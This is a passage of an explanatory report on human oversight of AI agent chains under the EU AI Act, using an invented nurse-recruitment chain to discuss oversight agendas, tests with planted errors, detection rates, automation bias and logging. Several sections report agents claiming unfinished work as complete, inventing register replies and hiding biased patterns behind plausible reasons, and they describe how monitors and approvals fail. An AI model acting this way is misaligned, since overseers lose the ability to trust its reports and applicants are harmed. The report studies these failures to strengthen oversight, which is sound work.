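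Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a scheduling conflict or a minor topic. Over a week, however, it disproportionately refuses students seeking supervision, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to this pattern but couldn't see it in any single refusal. Similarly, the scoring agent might take a few points off for each career break, always with a plausible explanation, and together these deductions could keep most parents of young children off the shortlist.

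A manager who delegates to an employee can rely on training, shared habits and conversation to convey what matters. Baum and colleagues argue that none of these is reliable with an agent, so the person in charge has to state the reasons in advance. They call the resulting document a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which for the recruitment chain might look like this:

- Purposes: find the ten best-qualified applicants for a hospital ward, and put not losing a qualified applicant ahead of speed.
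- Authorisation boundaries: the agents may query professional registers but may not contact applicants or search their social media.
- Considerations: part-time experience counts in full, and a career break is not a weakness in itself.
- Escalation triggers: call the recruiter if a date is unreadable, if no register covers a qualification, or if the chain rejects an unusually high share of foreign-trained applicants.

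The considerations are reasons that other reasons can override, not fixed rules. A career break should not normally count against a nurse, but it may matter if the register requires recent practice. Baum and colleagues want the agenda to preserve this structure, because a plain list of rules cannot cover every case.

After the agents have worked under an agenda, the person inspects the results and corrects any problems in the next version. An employer might realise that it cares about career breaks only after seeing how the chain treated them. Anticipatory oversight therefore includes retrospective review, and its escalation triggers determine when the chain must stop or call somebody. Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as a complement to reactive oversight.

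They also insist that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless something makes the agents follow it. That may be the model's training, constraints inside the agent's decision process, or outside controls such as access limits and automatic alarms. They distinguish four ways the arrangement can fail.

| Failure | Example in the recruitment chain | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The employer never says that part-time experience counts in full | The employer |
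| Translation | The employer says so, but the software cannot turn it into something the scoring agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The scoring agent receives the instruction and does not follow it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the results with the agenda | The employer, or the provider if the software did not keep what a reviewer needs |

The classification is useful because the same unfair shortlist could result from any of the four, and each needs a different fix. In a delegation chain, translation can fail at any handoff, for example when the orchestrator omits the instruction on part-time work from its brief to the scoring agent.

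Baum and colleagues hold that even when harm occurs and nobody was at fault, the person in charge must explain to those affected what happened, because that person had the chance to take precautions. They separate this duty from blame, which depends on whether the person has a justification or an excuse.

Baum and colleagues developed this account for one person who supervises one or more agents. They do not extend it to agents that negotiate with each other, to several people who share oversight, or to oversight by an institution. The recruitment agents work in a fixed order and do not negotiate, but the employer is an institution, and the provider will have set some of the limits itself. The table above therefore extends their account, mainly in deciding who is responsible for what.

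### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the agenda could meet regulatory requirements on paper without changing what the system does. An employer could write a thoughtful document, schedule inspections and file the reports while the chain went on scoring as before.

They reply that the framework makes an empty exercise easier to recognise. A genuine agenda includes reasons, a genuine inspection involves checking for patterns across many actions, and the person in charge remains answerable even if all the forms are in order. They do not claim that this prevents the illusion, and it will do little to deter an employer that expects nobody to check.

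Their account suggests a more practical test. They say an agent is responsive to a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. A provider could change the rule on part-time experience and rerun the same applications. If part-time workers' scores barely changed, the agenda would not be controlling the chain, however carefully the employer had written it.

### Whether advance limits count as oversight under Article 14

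Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use. Baum and colleagues argue that writing instructions beforehand can count as such oversight, and not merely as configuration, because each use of an agent has its own cycle of instruction, action and inspection. A person who revises the agenda between runs is overseeing a system that is already in service. This is convincing for a chain that handles many vacancies, but less so for an employer that runs it once.

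They then match their framework to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). Comparing results with the agenda helps the overseer detect unexpected performance (point (a)), which in agents often shows only as a pattern over many actions. An agenda that includes reasons helps the overseer interpret the output (point (c)). For overriding the output and stopping the system (points (d) and (e)), they rely on the ability to revise the agenda together with outside controls that hand a case back to a person.

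The match is strongest for point (a), because that point already concerns the system's operation as well as its output. It is weakest for point (d), because revising the agenda improves the next shortlist but does not restore an applicant left out of the current one. To restore that applicant, the recruiter still needs a gate, an alert or a review in time to change the result, so a provider could not rely on advance limits alone.

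Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer normally writes the agenda as part of its duties under Article 26, and that the provider must build a system that can follow one. They leave open whether writing an agenda could amount to a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider. That seems unlikely if the provider has assessed a range of permitted settings in advance and the deployer stays within it.

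They cite the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete, as evidence that current practice does not meet these conditions. Their most demanding conclusion is that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk system if anticipatory oversight is necessary and the technology cannot support it. They mean this as a moral judgment. Whether using the system anyway would also breach Article 14 depends on the case, because the Act ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context. On their view, an employer whose chain ignores a changed instruction about part-time work should go back to reading the applications, even if no authority would object to the chain.

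## Testing whether human oversight is effective

A provider can add gates, alerts, random samples and advance limits to the recruitment chain and still not know whether the recruiter catches the chain's mistakes. To find out, someone has to watch recruiters work on files whose errors are already known.

A provider might make three different claims about oversight, each of which needs its own evidence.

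| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The employer assigned an overseer | A name, a job description, a training certificate | Whether the recruiter can see more than ten summaries |
| The overseer had the means to act | Access to all 400 files, a control that restores rejected applicants, a working stop command, enough time | Whether the recruiter opens the right files and notices what is wrong |
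| The overseer detects and corrects failures | Results from runs that contained known errors | Whether the recruiter would do as well with other errors |

Only the third claim shows that people can oversee the system effectively, as Article 14(1) requires. Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish a role that someone actually carries out from one that is "merely formally assigned".

### Checklists and empirical tests

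*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers know that they tend to overtrust AI, that they are adequately trained on the system's limits, and that there is a stop button.

A checklist is cheap, and a small company can complete one without hiring a psychologist. It also catches faults such as a chain with no way to restore a rejected applicant. But the sample items support only the first two claims. Langer and colleagues point out that these items only restate Article 14. They add that nobody could write a complete list, because it might also have to cover the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

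In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by giving some recruiters ten summaries and others the full ranking. These tests produce evidence for the third claim, but they take time and expertise in human experiments. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear whether a provider should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

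Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. For the recruitment chain, the provider should run the test even if the checklist finds no problems, because a checklist cannot show whether recruiters notice misread dates. The checklist should still come first, since testing recruiters is of little use if they have no means of correcting the errors they find.

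### Hit rates and false alarms

An overseer can err by accepting a flawed output or by rejecting a sound one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, defines the hit rate as the share of incorrect recommendations that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate as the share of correct ones that it rejects. A tester needs to measure both rates, because an overseer who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%.

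The study also counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer names the actual fault. In a chain, an extraction agent might misread a date, and a recruiter might send the file back only because the applicant's career "looks odd". The recruiter would have found one flawed file by luck, and the provider would learn nothing that could help it find the other applicants with the same error.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a standard formula to combine the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells flawed cases from sound ones:

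d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Suppose one recruiter has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.53. A second recruiter has rates of 75% and 30%, which give a d′ of about 1.20. The second recruiter is worse at telling flawed files from sound ones, and catches more errors only by being more willing to flag any file.

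When an AI monitor chooses which files the recruiter reads, the two hit rates multiply. Take the 31 flawed files from the earlier calculation, and suppose the monitor flags 70% of them and the recruiter recognises 60% of those:

31 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 13

The monitor flags about 22 flawed files, and the recruiter catches 13 of those. Eighteen flawed files pass, about nine because the monitor missed them and nine because the recruiter read them and saw nothing wrong. Together, the monitor and recruiter catch 42% of flawed files, so a provider that advertised only the monitor's 70% hit rate would mislead employers.

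Making the monitor more sensitive may not help, because it gives the recruiter more false alarms to read. The figures below are also invented and are based on five minutes per file.

| | First monitor | More sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed files flagged, out of 31 | 22 (70%) | 28 (90%) |
| Sound files flagged, out of 369 | 18 (5%) | 92 (25%) |
| Reading time | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours |
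| Recruiter's hit rate on flagged files | 60% | 40% |
| Flawed files caught | 13 | 11 |

The more sensitive monitor is an improvement only if the recruiter's hit rate stays above about 47%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how escalating more actions can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The paper did not test people, so it shows how this effect could arise but not how many files a recruiter can read before it sets in.

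Agents' accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### How experienced users oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents several times a week for work, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

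The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely watched agents in real time. When they did watch, they mostly skimmed the agent's log. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that agents finished quickly.

The developers relied on four shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, assumed that a quick look would reveal any problems, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and admitted they were not qualified to judge the language. Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness if both run on the same model.

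Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is reasonable for a prototype. In recruitment, the equivalent shortcuts would be reading the summary instead of the CV and accepting "registration confirmed" as proof that the agent contacted the register. Either would let through errors that the chain conceals.

The interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed, because they record only what the developers said about their own work. Twelve of the 17 also worked at the same company as the researchers. The study is more useful for deciding which shortcuts to test for. Its participants were experts with an unusually good understanding of agents, so other overseers may well find oversight harder.

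### Errors that overseers miss

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured detection in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

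They rarely failed for lack of checking. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect:

| Stage | Defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Participant did some checking beyond the required minimum | 65 |
| The checking concerned a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Participant understood the evidence | 30 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 |

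Participants fixed two further defects by inspecting and editing the code themselves. An employer that judged oversight only by whether people had checked the agent's work would have recorded a success rate of 92%. Asking participants how confident they were would not have exposed most of the failures either, because they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed or failed to fix a defect.

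Showing overseers the agents' steps may not solve this problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, of 12 people each, that tested different ways to display the steps of an agent that operates a web browser. With the final design, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the results suggest that displaying plausible intermediate steps could make a bad shortlist more convincing.

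### Automation bias in hiring decisions

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a provider cannot simply use a figure from another field.

Two experiments resemble the recruitment example. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview in 1,526 scenarios. In each, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications and simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured a particular racial group. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

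Professional experience may not prevent this. In an experiment by European Commission researchers, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Neither experiment involved a delegation chain, but a chain may well make the problem worse. Wilson and colleagues' participants could read the résumés of candidates the AI did not recommend, whereas the recruiter in the invented example sees only the ten people the chain selected.

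### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both call it a core weakness of asking people to approve each action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

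Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and lists automatic approval as a factor in 80 of them. Some users had turned off approval requests because they would have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, the approval requests showed a technical command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Sending people fewer requests does not ensure that they consider each one more carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of these unauthorised actions. Another group first wrote general rules and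 then received about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unauthorised actions that reached them.

Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so the rules settled few decisions in advance. Yan's result is a concern for anticipatory oversight, because an escalation trigger is useful only if the person it alerts makes a good decision. Participants also reported a high level of control under every design, including the one that blocked the fewest unauthorised actions.

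The study is weaker evidence about fatigue itself, since participants spent only about 11 minutes on it. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. A few of the unauthorised actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

### Whether overseers get worse over time

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents take over the work, people practise it less, lose track of the details and have more requests to judge, so they become less able to notice mistakes. If developers train agents on the resulting approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that people approve easily, which would weaken oversight further.

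This position paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own experience, and an early study of people who wrote essays with AI. None of this directly measures how well the same people oversee agents after several months. The training loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility.

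Medicine provides some of the closest evidence of lost skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies at several clinics. After the clinics introduced AI-assisted detection, doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain part of the fall.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the objection some support. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the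 second. People may therefore improve when they learn what they missed, but recruiters seldom learn this because they don't see what happens to the applicants they reject.

The improvement may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only weak evidence. Still, it is a good reason to repeat a test after the recruiter has used the chain for some months without noticing a problem.

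### Planting errors in the chain

A provider can test the third claim by inserting errors and counting how many the recruiter catches and corrects. Mitchell and colleagues call such errors canaries. In the recruitment chain, the provider could plant errors at each handoff while running the chain on a copy of a past vacancy, so that the test does not affect anyone's chance of a job.

| Handoff | Planted error | Successful reversal |
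|---|---|---|
| 1. Extraction | A qualification date of 2012 becomes 2021 | The date is right, and the applicant has a new score and rank |
| 2. Checking | "Registration confirmed" for an applicant who is not in the register | The false claim is gone from the record, the score and the summary |
| 3. Scoring | The orchestrator's instruction omits the rule that part-time experience counts in full | Every part-time applicant has a new score |
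| 4. Summary | Four years without patient contact are missing | The recruiter reconsiders the applicant before issuing invitations |

The later agents should then process the flawed material as usual, because they may correct an error or make it harder to see. For each error, the provider can record whether an agent corrected it, whether the monitor flagged it, and whether the recruiter opened the file and recognised the fault. These records show what needs improvement. For example, training recruiters to read more carefully will achieve little if they seldom receive the flawed files.

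During a test, the recruiter should have the usual number of files, false alarms and other duties, and the usual deadline. Only a small share of the files should contain errors, and some runs should contain no planted errors. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began to suspect "a trap" after seeing the first results and checked more thoroughly from then on. An employer can reduce this effect by telling recruiters that tests take place but not when.

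The provider should measure three things:

- **Detection**: the hit rate for each kind of error, the false-alarm rate, and how often the recruiter names the right fault.
- **Time to act**: how long the recruiter takes to stop the chain or correct the error, compared with the time left before the employer sends invitations or rejections.
- **Successful reversal**: whether any effect of the error remains. A recruiter who corrects a date but does not rerun the ranking has detected the error without helping the applicant.

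Time to act matters even more in the payment chain, where nobody can recall a transfer.

Gan and Gan recommend testing people with and without the automated monitor, and testing the monitor alone on the same cases. Comparing the results can show whether recruiters defer to the monitor when they should rely on their own judgment, and what would happen if it failed. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, organisations with a better monitor detected 99.3% of errors while it worked, compared with 86.8% for those with a weaker one. But the organisations with the better monitor had let their staff's skills decline, so they caught only 21.5% of errors when it first failed, compared with 75.0% for the others. A provider could run the same comparison with real recruiters by switching off the monitor for one test vacancy.

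### Cost, artificial errors and the missing pass mark

The most practical objection is the time required. Suppose the provider runs four test vacancies with 31 planted errors in each. At 40 flagged files per vacancy, the recruiter needs about 13 hours. If the true combined hit rate is 42%, the 124 errors would be enough to estimate it to within about nine percentage points. For one kind of error with 31 examples, the margin is about 17 points. Four runs would reveal very little about the omitted instruction, because it can occur only once in each run.

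Preparation takes more time. Someone has to verify the files beforehand, or errors already in them will distort the count, and checking all 1,600 at five minutes each takes about 133 hours. But a provider can use the same material with many employers, as long as no recruiter sees it twice. A small employer could rely mainly on the provider's results and plant a few errors of its own. Regular testing is not unusual in other high-risk work. Gan and Gan note that licensed nuclear reactor operators in the United States must pass an operating test every year.

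Another objection is that planted errors are artificial. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their study, in which participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. A provider could therefore achieve almost any hit rate by choosing easy or difficult errors. It can make the result more credible by copying errors from real complaints and audits, letting an outsider choose among them, and reporting each kind separately. It can also measure the recruiter's hit rate on natural errors in a random sample. If that rate is much lower, the planted errors were too easy. Even a good result applies only to the kinds of error tested.

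Fairness is harder to test because, as Langer and colleagues point out, it has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. A provider can still plant a specific unfairness, such as deducting ten points for every foreign degree, and see whether the recruiter notices, but this test would not show that the normal scores are fair.

There is also no agreement on how many errors an overseer must catch to pass, although the draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a provider could justify its choice in hindsight as the best available.

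A provider can avoid this problem by writing down a target before the test and explaining how it follows from the possible harm. Gan and Gan would set the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, because an organisation that tolerates more false alarms can catch more errors with the same staff. In one of their simulations, allowing a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raised detection from 50.0% to 78.9%. The recruitment provider would have to weigh that gain against the extra hours and the risk of fatigue.

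The provider can also use a test without a pass mark to compare designs. If recruiters with ten summaries reverse 5% of the planted errors and recruiters with the full ranking and alerts reverse 42%, the second design is clearly better. Whether 42% is good enough depends on what happens to the applicants in the 18 flawed files that still pass. The provider has a reasonable case if most of those errors are too small to change the shortlist, but it should improve the chain before selling it if several would keep a qualified nurse from an interview.

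## Logs that let a person reconstruct a chain

A test with planted errors shows how often recruiters notice them, but when a real applicant complains about a rejection, nobody knows in advance which of the 1,600 intermediate outputs was wrong, or whether any was. The employer and the provider can find out only if the chain recorded what each agent received and produced.

### What Article 12 requires

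Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German association of electrical engineers, lists three purposes these logs must serve: helping to detect emerging risks and significant changes to the system, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when each use began and ended and who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment chain therefore has to work out which events to log for these three purposes.

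Other forms of oversight depend on these records. Retrospective review, for example, would be impossible if the software deleted each record once the next agent had used it. But even a complete log can protect applicants only if someone reads it. A provider could comply with Article 12 and still breach Article 14 by giving the recruiter only ten summaries and no practical way to use the rest of the log.

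### A log record for one handoff

Suppose the vacancy is for an experienced ward nurse, and applicant 217 qualified in 2012. The extraction agent swaps two digits and records 2021. The orchestrator then sends the extracted record to the checking agent. A useful log entry for this handoff might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:14:07 UTC |
| Parent task | Shortlist for ward nurse, run 88; follows extraction record 217 |
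| Sending agent | Orchestrator, version 4.2 |
| Receiving agent | Checking agent, version 2.7 |
| Authority delegated | May query the nursing register about this applicant; may not contact the applicant or pass the record on |
| Input | Extracted record 217, including "qualified 2021" and a registration number |
| Output | "Registration confirmed" |
| Independently checked result | Register's reply, saved by ordinary software: valid, first registered in 2012 |
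| Human decision | None |

The link to the parent task is necessary because the chain processes many applications at once, so the order of the log entries does not show which ones belong together. The recorded version should cover the language model and the standing instructions as well as the agent's code, since a change to any of them can change the result.

The authority field lets a reviewer see whether an agent exceeded its permissions and whether the orchestrator passed on the limits the recruiter set. Recording "none" in the human decision field is better than leaving it empty, because an empty field might mean the software lost the entry.

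### Tracing a wrongly rejected applicant

Applicant 217 asks the employer why it rejected a nurse with 16 years' experience. A reviewer starts with the ranking and works backwards:

1. The ranking record has applicant 217 in sixtieth place with a score of 61. The applicant in tenth place scored 74.
2. In the scoring record, the input says "qualified 2021", and the agent gives too little experience as its reason for the low score.
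3. In the checking record, the register's reply gives 2012 as the year of first registration. The orchestrator had asked only whether the registration was valid, so the checking agent confirmed it and ignored the conflicting dates.
4. In the extraction record, the input is a CV that says 2012 and the output says 2021.

The reviewer now knows where the mistake began and why the check did not catch it. Reading four records and a CV might take fifteen minutes, compared with about 27 hours for a quick look at all 1,600 outputs. The reviewer then corrects the date and reruns the scoring and ranking with the same versions to find out whether the mistake caused the rejection. If applicant 217 now scores 78 and ranks sixth, it probably did.

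The records can also help applicants who have not complained. A nurse almost certainly did not register nine years before qualifying, so the provider can search for every file that dates registration before qualification. The search takes seconds and might find three more people. The provider could run it automatically after each vacancy, so that the mistake would trigger an alert before the employer sends any rejections.

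If the recruiter restores applicant 217 to the shortlist, the log should also record the recruiter's identity, the time, the evidence on the screen and the reason for the change. Otherwise, a later reviewer would see that the shortlist had changed but not whether a person or an agent changed it.

### Influence and self-reports

The scoring record shows that the agent received the wrong date, but not how much the date affected the score. The agent's stated reason may not be the real one. Rerunning the step with each date gives better evidence, but the same model may give the same applicant different scores, so one rerun isn't enough. If 20 runs with the wrong date produce scores from 55 to 67, and 20 with the right date produce scores from 72 to 84, the date clearly matters. If the two ranges largely overlap, the reviewer cannot tell whether the date changed the outcome.

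A fair rerun also requires everything the agent had to work with. If the scoring agent assesses all 400 applicants in one session, earlier applicants may influence how it scores later ones, so the log has to include the earlier messages. The provider also has to be able to run the old version of the model, which may be impossible if it rents the model from a company that has since withdrawn it.

The output field has a different weakness, because agents sometimes report work they did not do. In the record above, ordinary software therefore saves the register's reply where the agent cannot edit it. This works when there is an outside fact to record, but it doesn't help much with the score of 61, which no register can confirm.

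### Agents from several companies

The chain is harder to trace if another company runs the checking agent, because that company then holds the log of the query to the register. The two companies' logs may use different names for the same applicant, and their timestamps may not match. To help with this, the orchestrator can give each task a number that every company must log. The company running the checking agent can then find its entries for the task without knowing the applicant's name.

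Agents need identifiers for the same reason. A reviewer learns little from the name "checking agent" if the seller has ten versions in use, so the identifier should cover the company, the version and the particular run. If the chain crosses companies, the identifier should also be verifiable, as Nugteren proposes. A digital signature can show that a message came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody altered it on the way, but a signed "registration confirmed" may still be wrong.

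Identifiers can also get lost when agents delegate. Suppose the checking agent passes the query to another agent and lets it use the same login. The register's log would then show only the checking agent. Giving each agent its own credential, which states on whose behalf it acts, would preserve the link back to the recruiter. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative includes work on agent identity and security. Common identifiers would make it much easier to match logs from different suppliers. But NIST's standards are voluntary, and following them would not create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

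Even with matching identifiers, the provider needs permission to see the seller's log. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that when another company takes over the original provider's role, for example by substantially modifying the system, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This would help the new provider understand why an agent tends to misread dates, but none of it is a record of what happened to applicant 217. A provider that buys an agent should therefore secure access to such records in its contract with the seller, before a complaint arises.

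### Personal data in the log

A log detailed enough to explain one rejection contains a lot of information about all 400 applicants. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also bars a company from keeping identifiable data for longer than it needs them. CVs can also reveal a disability, a pregnancy or trade union membership, and a log that copied the full CV at every handoff would store this information four times.

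The provider can avoid most of the copying by keeping each CV once, in a store that few people can open, and putting only a reference in the log. It can also log a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. A reviewer can use the hash to confirm that the stored CV is the one the agent received. Hashing does not make data anonymous, because someone who has the hash of a qualification year can calculate the hash of every year since 1960 and see which one matches. Once the employer deletes the CV, a reviewer cannot recover it from the hash.

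Replacing names with numbers reduces the harm from a leak, but somebody must keep the list that matches numbers to names, or the employer can't find applicant 217's records. Similarly, if the provider deletes applicants' country of training from the log, a reviewer can't check whether the chain rejected too many foreign-trained nurses.

The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Applicants who complain after eight months may find that their records are gone. Keeping everything for ten years would solve that problem but would be hard to justify under the GDPR. A reasonable compromise might be to keep full records until the period for legal claims ends, and only totals and error types after that. The logs also contain data about recruiters, and an employer that uses them to count how many files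 each recruiter opens per hour would encourage the quick approvals that oversight should prevent.

### The draft logging standards

Two draft standards would add technical detail to Article 12. Nannini and colleagues described the working draft prEN 18229-1, as of January 2026, as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. The committee has since split it. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité, lists prEN 18229-1 as the part on logging and prEN 18229-3 as the part on human oversight.

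The other draft is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one fits it into the Act and contains the annex on which a presumption of conformity rests. The European draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so anyone who follows the European standard must also follow some or all of the international one.

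CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18229-1, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Under this definition, if the checking agent never contacts the register, the log could record the missing query as an event. The draft's examples are mostly technical, such as sensor readings, processor load and security status, and do not mention agents.

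The definition of traceability may be a bigger problem for a chain. It requires, for the purposes of Article 12, that the logs allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The recruitment chain passes that test even in the case of applicant 217, because every agent was the version the provider sold and the chain was ranking nurses, as intended. Much less detailed records than those in the trace could satisfy this definition, so any duty to log individual handoffs would have to come from the draft's other clauses.

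The "events to log" clauses are the most relevant. The public sample gives only their titles, so the examples in the right-hand column are an interpretation.

| Subject of the clause | What the recruitment chain might record |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations relevant to systems presenting a risk | An unusually high share of rejections among foreign-trained nurses |
| Other events relevant to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | A conflict between the register's date and the extracted one |
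| Potential substantial modifications | A new language model behind the scoring agent |
| Post-market monitoring | Recruiters' corrections, sorted by type of error |
| Support for the deployer's monitoring | Alerts, failed register queries and stop commands |

The provider must base the level of traceability on the system's purpose and the hazardous situations it has identified. If a harm is irreversible, CEN-CENELEC would require the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A rejection is hard to reverse once another nurse has taken the job, and a pattern of discrimination may take more than a year to emerge. The provider could therefore have to keep logs well beyond six months, which increases the conflict with data minimisation.

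CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, fits agent chains more closely. It names "decision handoffs" between interacting AI systems as a possible source of log data. An entry can contain a time, a source identifier, the type of event, the data and a severity level. People can also add entries, for instance when they override a result. The delegated authority and the independently checked result, both fields in the record for applicant 217, have no direct counterpart among these entry components.

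The same draft requires links between entries only if they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider could cite these conditions to avoid linking handoffs, but the provider of a recruitment system would have a weak case, because the system's risk is that an early error affects a later score, and attaching a task number is easy. The provider must also explain in its technical documentation how it decides which events to log, so an authority could ask why it left the handoffs out.

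CEN-CENELEC also warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. These drawbacks matter for a system that records thousands of sensor readings a second. The recruitment chain's 1,600 log entries, at 20 kilobytes each, take up 32 megabytes, about as much as a few phone photos. Its main logging costs are protecting the data and paying someone to examine it.

Neither draft clearly rules out logs that agents write about themselves. prEN 18229-1 requires automatic recording and defines "automatic" as functioning without human intervention, so such logs would qualify. The international draft does require logs to represent events accurately. A provider whose agents sometimes invent register replies could hardly meet that requirement with such logs, but an explicit rule would be clearer.

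Neither standard yet gives a provider legal protection. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from Serbia's standards body, lists 28 May 2026 as the start of a twelve-week vote on prEN 18229-1. The vote should have ended in August, and the page forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along, having reached its final draft by June, according to Smith. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an undated German project page, also lists the European version as a final draft. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in early December that the quality management standard was the first under the AI Act to receive a reference in the Official Journal.

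### Whether every action needs evidence

The drafts let a provider choose which events to log, largely according to risk. In spring 2026, contributors to the European Commission's Futurium forum debated whether oversight of agents requires evidence for each action. *Article 14 at runtime*, the post that started the discussion, argues that it does. An agent may have permission to read, export and delete data, and each action can look harmless on its own, but together they may amount to theft. The post therefore calls for every consequential action to have a recorded decision to permit it, deny it or send it to a person, along with the reason. It also calls for a range with each risk score, because a risk estimated at 0.4 deserves more caution if the true value could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85 than if it is between 0.35 and 0.45.

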